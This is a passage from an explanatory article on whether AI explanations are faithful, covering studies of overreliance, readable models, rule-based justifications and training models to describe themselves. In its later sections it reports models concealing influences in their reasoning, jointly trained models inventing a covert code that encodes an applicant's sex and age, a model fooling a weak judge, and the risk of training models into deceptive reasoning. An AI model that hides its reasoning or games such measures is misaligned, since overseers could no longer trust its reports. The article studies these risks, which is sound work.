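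Belton and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Extra information may make a mistake harder to spot because there is more to read. Or a rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it instead of whether it makes sense. For example, someone who reads that the algorithm refuses applicants with a debt collection account may confirm that the applicant has one and check nothing else. The control group's explanation also included the income that the algorithm ignored, which may have made the omission easier to notice.

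The average scores depend partly on which cases were chosen. All four groups judged the two correct decisions about equally well, with more than 90% right, so the explanations would have made less difference overall if most decisions had been correct. Because the control group also received an explanation, the experiment can't show whether any of the explanations was better than no explanation.

### Operators who can overrule the system

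Doctors, unlike loan applicants, know the subject well enough to form their own opinion. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations helped 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants recognise a bad model. The participants saw real cases of acute respiratory failure, along with a model's rating of whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Half also saw a heatmap showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model had based its rating on.

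According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, clinicians got about 73% of diagnoses right on their own. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps explaining its output and by 4.4 with them. The study also tested models trained to be biased, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help clinicians recover from the drop.

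The heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients. To spot the fault, a clinician had to notice that these features were irrelevant to the diagnosis and work out that the model might be using bone density as a sign of age. A sentence such as "The model rated pneumonia as likely because the patient is over 80" would have made the fault easier to see. Similarly, any doctor could see that something was wrong with the pneumonia model described earlier, because it showed asthma lowering a patient's risk.

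Heatmaps may add little even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant.

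Researchers outside medicine have found that explanations can make people follow an AI system too readily. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from a model about as accurate as they were, on tasks that included judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law school entrance questions. People did better with the advice than without it, but adding explanations didn't improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Accepting wrong advice is known as overreliance.

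This makes some apparently positive results hard to interpret. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations improved accuracy. But the study included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made clinicians agree with the AI would have raised their accuracy.

Suppose that, on yes-or-no questions, an explanation raises people's agreement with correct advice from 70% to 80% and with wrong advice from 30% to 50%. If all the advice is correct, their accuracy rises by 10 points. If only 60% is correct, the added agreement with correct advice raises overall accuracy by 6 points, but the added agreement with wrong advice lowers it by 8, so accuracy falls by 2 points. A test of explanations therefore has to include wrong advice, preferably in about the proportion operators would meet in practice.

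### When explanations help

In some experiments, explanations did reduce overreliance. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people thought aloud as they guessed people's incomes and classified biographies with the help of AI predictions. Some explanations scored how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. Others showed two similar examples from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each.

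The feature scores did not make people more accurate than they were without AI, and led them to accept more wrong predictions. The examples reduced overreliance, and people who used them outperformed both the AI and people working alone. One reason was that an example can reveal the AI's weaknesses. If the AI misjudged the income of someone very similar, a reader has good reason to doubt its current prediction, even without knowing how to read a contribution score.

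The study was small, and 73% of the participants either used machine learning tools often or considered themselves experts. Thinking aloud may also have made them more careful than usual. Other studies have had mixed results, and in one of them examples worked less well than feature scores. In a lender's data, the similar examples are other customers' records, which an operator could see more easily than an affected person.

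A better-known account of overreliance is that checking takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people used a simulated AI to find their way out of mazes. How much people relied on wrong advice depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to understand, and how much money a correct answer earned. An explanation can therefore help if reading it is much easier than solving the problem alone. Chen and colleagues take this work to suggest that many current explanations fail because they take too much effort to verify.

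The effort of checking may also explain some of the results on credit decisions. People only had to compare two entries to spot a wrong record, and more than 90% of every group challenged the refusal. Criticising the algorithm's logic required them to decide for themselves what a good lender should consider, and the extra details about how the algorithm worked made them less likely to do so.

Expertise seems to help when it is the kind needed to interpret the explanation. The clinicians in the Michigan experiment knew a lot about lungs but still had to interpret a heatmap. In an earlier child welfare study cited by Chen and colleagues, less experienced caseworkers followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior ones did more screening of their own. Experience may have helped the senior staff judge cases without relying entirely on the score.

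Operators can also make people put in more effort. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people stop and think before accepting the AI's advice. These reduced overreliance, but people liked them less. A company that chooses explanations by asking readers which they prefer could therefore reject the one that helps them catch the most mistakes. Belton and colleagues recommend testing whether people make better decisions instead of relying on what they report, because in their experiment the participants who felt more confident were, on average, worse at judging the algorithm.

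## Can a system be built so that its explanations are faithful?

Developers usually build a system to make decisions and add the explanations afterwards. They can instead choose a design that ties the explanation to the decision. They can use a model simple enough to read, have the system decide by explicit rules, make the decision depend only on the written reasons, or train a language model to describe its own behaviour. Each design prevents some of the errors described so far, but they have different drawbacks.

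| Design | What it ensures | Main cost | How a stated reason can still be unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Anyone with the data can recompute the score | It rarely works on text or images | The notice shortens the model to one or two reasons |
| Explicit rules | The record lists the rules that produced the decision | Someone has to write the rules | A learned component misjudges whether a condition holds |
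| Decision from reasons alone | The last step sees only the text | The last step loses information about the case | The text hints at facts it doesn't state |
| Training for faithfulness | No guarantee, but better explanations on average | Training data and computing time | The decision depends on something the training didn't cover |

### Models people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that a separate explanation of a complicated model has to be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, a lender could use the explanation to make decisions and discard the model. For important decisions, she wanted organisations to use a readable model whenever it performs as well as an unreadable one.

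Lenders have used scorecards, one kind of readable model, for decades. The fraud model described earlier, with points for a new device, a new country and the combination, is simple enough to print as a scorecard. A user who receives it can work out what would have kept the account active, and nobody has to divide the points for the combination between the device and the country. But if the platform's notice has room for only one reason, someone still has to choose between the two.

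Rudin thought that readable models can be as accurate as unreadable ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or number of earlier arrests. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. She also argued that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

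The history of the pneumonia model supports both sides. In the 1990s, a neural network predicted deaths much better than logistic regression, a kind of weighted sum (an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77). The researchers still decided not to use the network on patients, because it might have learned other patterns as dangerous as the one about asthma, and they couldn't look for them. Choosing a readable model at the time therefore meant accepting less accurate predictions. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same data with a model that adds up one curve for each fact and a few for pairs of facts. It was about as accurate as the best unreadable models they tried, and doctors could see the curve for asthma and correct it.

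How much accuracy a readable model loses depends partly on how hard someone looks for a good one, and the search takes expertise and sometimes a lot of computing. Success on a few datasets also doesn't guarantee success on others. For a company like Stripe that weighs hundreds of interacting risk factors, losing a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy would mean 1,000 more mistakes in every million payments.

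Text and images are harder. A single pixel means nothing, and a word can mean opposite things in two posts, so no short list of points can determine whether a post is a threat. For images, Rudin proposed a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and shows the viewer the matches. Nobody can read how the network computes the resemblance, so the viewer can see that it matched one bird's head to another, but not whether it did so because of the shape, the colour or the background.

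A readable model can also be unfair in ways that reading it doesn't reveal. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used an opaque model that was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality as possible fraudsters. If the model had been a readable scorecard, any inspector could have seen whether nationality was on it. But the disparity could also have come from inputs correlated with nationality, and each of those might have looked harmless.

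### Rules that leave a record

A program that decides by rules can record each rule it uses and give that record as its explanation. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) describes how s(CASP), which answers questions from a set of logical rules, does this. It starts with the question, finds a rule that would settle it, and tries to establish each of the rule's conditions in the same way. The steps that succeed form a justification tree.

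One of their examples recommends a treatment for Peter, who is short-sighted. In plain English, the tree reads roughly as follows:

- Peter should have an intraocular lens, which a surgeon implants in the eye, because he needs a corrective lens and neither glasses nor contact lenses are suitable.
  - He needs a corrective lens because he is short-sighted and laser surgery is not an option.
    - Surgery is not an option because he is short of money, being a student without rich parents.
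  - Glasses are unsuitable because he likes sports and so cares about practicality.
  - Contact lenses are unsuitable because he is afraid to touch his eyes.

The tree is the proof that produced the answer, so it can't cite a rule that played no part, as an explanation written afterwards could. It can still mislead someone who doesn't know the system's conventions. The program has no information about Peter's parents, but it concludes that they aren't rich because, with an ordinary "not", any statement it can't prove counts as false. A careful translation would be "We have no record that your parents are rich", which would show Peter what to correct. s(CASP) has a separate symbol for statements established to be false, so the programmer can distinguish them from statements that are only unproven.

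Someone who has been refused usually wants to know why a rule did not apply to them. To answer, s(CASP) turns each rule into a list of the ways it can fail. In this program, laser surgery requires a patient to be short-sighted, to have enough money and not to need a corrective lens. The rule can therefore fail in three ways:

1. The patient is not short-sighted.
2. The patient is short-sighted but short of money.
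3. The patient is short-sighted and has enough money but needs a corrective lens.

s(CASP) finds only one reason because each line excludes the ones before it. Peter's need for a corrective lens also rules out surgery, but his tree lists only money. Arias and colleagues chose this design to keep explanations short and searches fast, since justifying everything can make the number of justifications grow exponentially with program size. They suggest an option that lists all the alternatives.

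That option matters a great deal for a refusal. Suppose an agency wrote the US public housing rules this way, with the asset limit ahead of the rule about owning a home. The family with both problems would get a tree that named only its assets. The tree would record the proof exactly, but advice based on it would fail just as the language model's did. To avoid this, the agency would have to ask for every proof, much as Arunkumar, in the best prompt, asked language models for every rule.

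A system that reasons from rules also needs a source for them, and Prajescu and Confalonieri call it a complex task to put legal cases into a form that lets software extract rules. Even one precedent may need three rules: one that favours the plaintiff, one that favours the defendant, and one that determines which of the first two prevails. They also describe LORE, a method that tests how an opaque model responds to different inputs and then generates an if-then rule to match. In a notice, this rule would look just like one from s(CASP), but it is a post-hoc explanation, and the model may never have followed any such rule.

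### Translating a manual into checks

Organisations already have many written rules, and a language model can help turn them into software. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) does this for laboratory robots. The system translates each sentence of a safety manual into six fields: the type of hazard, the substances, the actions covered, the condition to check, the severity and the response. It turns a warning not to mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite into a check that runs whenever the robot is about to pour, transfer or mix. The guard blocks the action if the destination container already holds an incompatible substance.

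The guard checks each action just before the robot carries it out, then allows, changes or blocks it, and logs every violation. A log entry can therefore identify the check that stopped the robot, but that check may differ from the rule in the manual. On rules from sources the translator had not seen in training, it reproduced the correct condition exactly in only 23.1% of cases. Exact agreement is a strict standard because differently worded conditions can mean the same thing, but a more lenient score was still only 36.7 out of 100.

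In simulated laboratory tasks, the rate of unsafe events was 23.8% with this translator, 34.2% with translation by simple pattern matching, and 39.5% with an untrained version of the translator's core language model. The abstract describes the drop from 39.5% to 23.8% as a reduction "after monitor compilation", but the guard compiled the rules in both cases, so the figures show the benefit of better translation, not of having a guard.

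An operator who reads "blocked: incompatible chemicals" should be able to see the original sentence from the manual beside the compiled check, so that a bad translation is visible. The guard rejects translations that don't fit its format, and if nobody repairs them, the robot can break a rule in the manual without leaving any record that the rule existed. The guard also estimates risk from the robot's speed, its surroundings, the chemicals and its own uncertainty. A warning based on that estimate needs a different explanation, because it doesn't come from a sentence in the manual.

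### The judgement underneath the rule

Even a correct rule needs someone or something to decide whether its conditions are met. In the simulation, LabGuard has accurate data on what each container holds, but in a real laboratory a camera might have to read a label. If the camera mistakes water for acid, LabGuard will block a safe action and correctly report that it did so under the acid rule. The record will show exactly which rule LabGuard applied, but the label reader may be a neural network with no readable reasons. Similarly, in content moderation, "We removed this post because it contains a threat" may cite the right rule without explaining why a classifier classed the post as a threat.

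In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose limiting this problem by giving learned components only narrow jobs, such as recognising objects. A logical program makes the larger decisions by comparing its beliefs with a set of plans. All information from the rest of the robot passes through, or is copied to, a central unit, which stores it for later explanations. They illustrate the design with a robot that patrols a nuclear waste store, but they have not built the system.

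In the example, an inspector asks, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The explaining component runs the instruction through the decision program without moving the robot. The program fails to select the matching plan, and the robot answers that its map places the waypoint closer to a storage drum than the robot is allowed to go. This is better evidence than a language model's guess about what it would do, because the answer comes from running the program that makes the decision. A bank could do the same by letting customers submit a trial application.

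A dry run may stop at the first obstacle. If Waypoint X is also in an area of high radiation, the inspector might learn that only after someone moves the drum. To find every obstacle, the program would have to keep checking after the first failure.

The robot's answers also describe what it believes. In another example, it changes course and explains that its sensors indicate an obstacle ahead. That explanation is faithful even if the obstacle is a shadow, and Luckcuck and colleagues suggest showing the operator an image so that they can check. Existing software can prove that a program of this kind will always follow certain rules, but these proofs are also limited to what the robot believes. One sample property is that the robot will eventually believe it has reached its goal, and that belief could be wrong. A removal notice could be worded in the same way: "Our classifier rated this post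 as a threat, and we remove posts it rates that way."

### Decisions that see only the reasons

When a single language model reads an application, writes reasons and gives a verdict, the reasons may have no effect on the verdict. A developer can make the verdict depend on them by having one model read the application and write the reasons, then having a second model or a person decide after reading only that text. A fact that leaves no trace in the text can't affect the verdict. In Siegel and colleagues' terms, the explanation has causal faithfulness by construction.

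This design fails most simply when the text contains the verdict. If the text ends with "so this applicant is too risky", the second model can copy that conclusion and ignore the rest. The developer can remove the conclusion, but the first model may still have reached a decision before it wrote anything. If it counted the applicant's age against her, it could list her two late payments and leave out her ten years of steady income. Every sentence would be true, and the second model would refuse her because of the late payments. The text would explain the second model's decision, but not why the first model selected those facts.

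Wording can also carry information. "She has an adequate income" and "She has a healthy income" can describe the same salary and lead to different decisions. A mention of a school or a neighbourhood may let the second model infer an applicant's ethnicity. If the developer trains both models together to reproduce past decisions, the models could develop a code that nobody intended, because training rewards any wording that helps the second model match those decisions. A choice between two synonyms in five places gives 2⁵ = 32 versions of the same letter, which is enough to encode an applicant's sex and one of 16 age groups without mentioning either.

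Separate software can test for such a code by rewording the reasons before the second model reads them. If the meaning stays the same but the decision changes, the wording influenced the decision in a way the reasons don't state. Rewording would not reveal which facts the first model left out. A fixed form, with boxes for income and late payments, leaves less room for both problems, but also less room for anything unusual about the case, such as a late payment caused by the bank's error.

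In a post about their simulatability study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues accept that explanations tend to be more faithful when the answer depends on them, but call relying on this "unsustainable". They expect more capable models to do more of their reasoning internally, before they write anything. Splitting the work between two models guarantees that the second needs the first's text, but a capable first model can still reach a verdict internally and then write whatever text will produce it.

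### Training models to describe themselves

If a model can decide without writing its reasons down, developers can still train it to report them accurately. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward chains of thought that help another model predict what the first will do. In their main experiments, the training works like this:

1. They add a cue to a question, such as the user's own opinion, and run the model with and without it.
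2. A second model, the simulator, reads the chain of thought from the version with the cue and predicts the answer without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its chain of thought to be explicit about the cue's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to make the simulator's prediction correct.
4. They train the model to produce the successful chains and avoid the failed ones, then repeat the process.

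The training discourages the model from hiding the cue's influence, but not from following the cue. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut, and the user suggests that it was no big deal. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion and agreed with it, but gave only other reasons for its answer. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," and gave the same answer as before.

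A model could appear more honest just by blaming the cue every time, so Hase and Potts use a score that penalises false admissions:

G-mean = √(share of real influences detected × share of other cases correctly cleared)

After training, the simulator detected 87% of real influences on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, up from 12%, and raised false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. The G-mean was therefore at least √(0.87 × 0.97) = 0.92. On four sets of questions, the score rose by 31 to 48 points out of 100. On one model, training also beat the best prompt tested by 25 points, even though that prompt described the whole test. Training usually lowered accuracy on the questions themselves by one or two points.

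The improvement carried over to cues the model had not seen in training and to other sets of questions, but not to cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. In that experiment, the score for ordinary cues rose from 34 to 72, but the score for discouraging cues rose only from 53 to 57. This gap is worrying for refusals, because the deciding fact is often a reason not to do something.

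Hase and Potts also trained models on more general variations, such as the same question about different things, but the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. The chains of thought became more informative on two of the four sets of questions, while on the other two the model's answers just became easier to predict without them. Training on cues did not improve results on these variations. So a lender has little assurance that a model trained to disclose one kind of influence will disclose another.

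### Keeping up with a changing model

Training a model to explain itself can also change how it decides, so its explanations might describe how it decided before the training. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that explanations need not become outdated in this way. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt were removed. In one task, that part described the user, for example as a fiction writer or a kindergarten teacher, and the model had to say whether it would refuse or comply without that description.

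All the training examples described the original model. But when the trained model's behaviour differed from the original's, its explanations matched its own behaviour 63% of the time on refusals, and 79% and 82% on two tests of excessive agreement with users. This worked only if the training also kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones; otherwise, the explanations described the original model better than the trained one. In another test, other training changed the model's behaviour at the same time, and its explanations changed to match without new examples. This would be very useful if it held more widely, because companies update their models often, but Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single narrow task.

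Explanations also collapsed when 40% or more of the training examples were random errors. Training Qwen on examples from another model, Llama, still worked reasonably well, although those examples were right about Qwen only 53% of the time. Qwen described its own behaviour correctly in 69% of cases, compared with 88% when trained on its own examples. Systematic errors may do less harm than random ones, but the experiments don't settle this.

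Models can also learn to report how much weight they give to different factors, which is closer to what a credit notice needs. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) taught GPT-4o the preferences of 100 imaginary buyers through examples of their choices. One buyer, Macbeth, chose between flats using random weights for five features, such as ceiling height. The examples never stated these weights, and because they were random, the model could not guess them from common sense.

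The weights that GPT-4o reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights it used. Training it on correct reports for half of the buyers raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74. The training also raised the correlation for preferences that nobody had taught the model, from 0.46 to 0.71. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result for people on similar tasks is about 0.80. A correlation of 0.74 still leaves nearly half of the variation in the weights unexplained, so a notice that listed the top two factors would sometimes list the wrong ones.

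Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what patterns inside Llama 3.1 8B represent. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100, compared with 70 for Qwen3-8B and at most 74 for a Llama model almost nine times as large. Two close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B scored 77, so models with similar internals share the advantage, and it only resembles the self-knowledge that Karvonen and colleagues failed to find. Li and colleagues also fed the internal patterns directly into the explaining model, whereas Karvonen and colleagues gave their models only text. A company could therefore train a copy of its model as a dedicated explainer and leave the deciding model unchanged.

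### Better explanations or better scores?

All these methods train a model on some measure of faithfulness, and a model can improve on a measure without becoming more faithful. For example, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) created training examples by identifying a word that influenced each decision and inserting it into a standard sentence. Truly faithful examples were unavailable, so the paper called these "pseudo-faithful", meaning that a test was more likely to rate them as faithful.

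Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, measured how far an improvement on one faithfulness test extends to others. They had three small models write several chains of thought for each question, scored the chains with one test, and trained the models to favour the highest-scoring ones. Four of the tests alter the chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with meaningless symbols or rewording it. Training on one of these four improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons, or two thirds, which is better than chance.

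Some of the tests reward opposite behavior, since rewording should leave the answer unchanged while the other alterations should change it. After training on inserted mistakes, the models did worse on the rewording test in 8 of 12 cases. A model that changed its answer after any edit to the text would do well on three of the tests, but its stated reasons would be less reliable because their exact wording would affect the decision.

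A fifth test makes the model forget the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Training on this test improved results on the other tests in 47 of 55 comparisons, so Sun and colleagues consider it the safer test to train on. It is still a proxy, and they say they compared the tests but did not establish whether any of them is valid.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced a method meant to make honesty the easiest way to get a high score. A model answers a request and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. The report earns a reward only for honesty, and admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model will tend to confess even if the judge that awards the score is easy to fool.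 If the judge accepts half of all lies, honesty still earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts more than half of honest confessions. The judge can easily check a confession that points to the exact fault.

They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The judge became worse at spotting these failures in the answers. But the confessions, scored by the same judge, became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all the failures. This is the best evidence here that training against an imperfect measure can improve the property it is meant to measure.

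The method works better for deliberate shortcuts than for hidden influences. Barak and colleagues found that models were less likely to confess when they had failed because they were confused. On tests of whether a hint or bias had affected an answer, a monitor often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. A lender could instruct its model not to consider postcodes and ask it to report whether it had complied, but the report would miss any influence of postcodes that the model hadn't detected.

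Hase and Potts reward chains of thought directly. Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider this unsafe in the most advanced models, because it could teach them to write deceptive reasoning. Confession training avoids this risk by rewarding only a text separate from the chain of thought. Mayne and colleagues would like developers to use simulatability as a training goal, but a company that did so could no longer rely on the same measure to judge the result. Its auditors would need to test the model with cases, observers and kinds of influence not used in training. Hase and Potts's results with discouraging cues show how much such a test can find.
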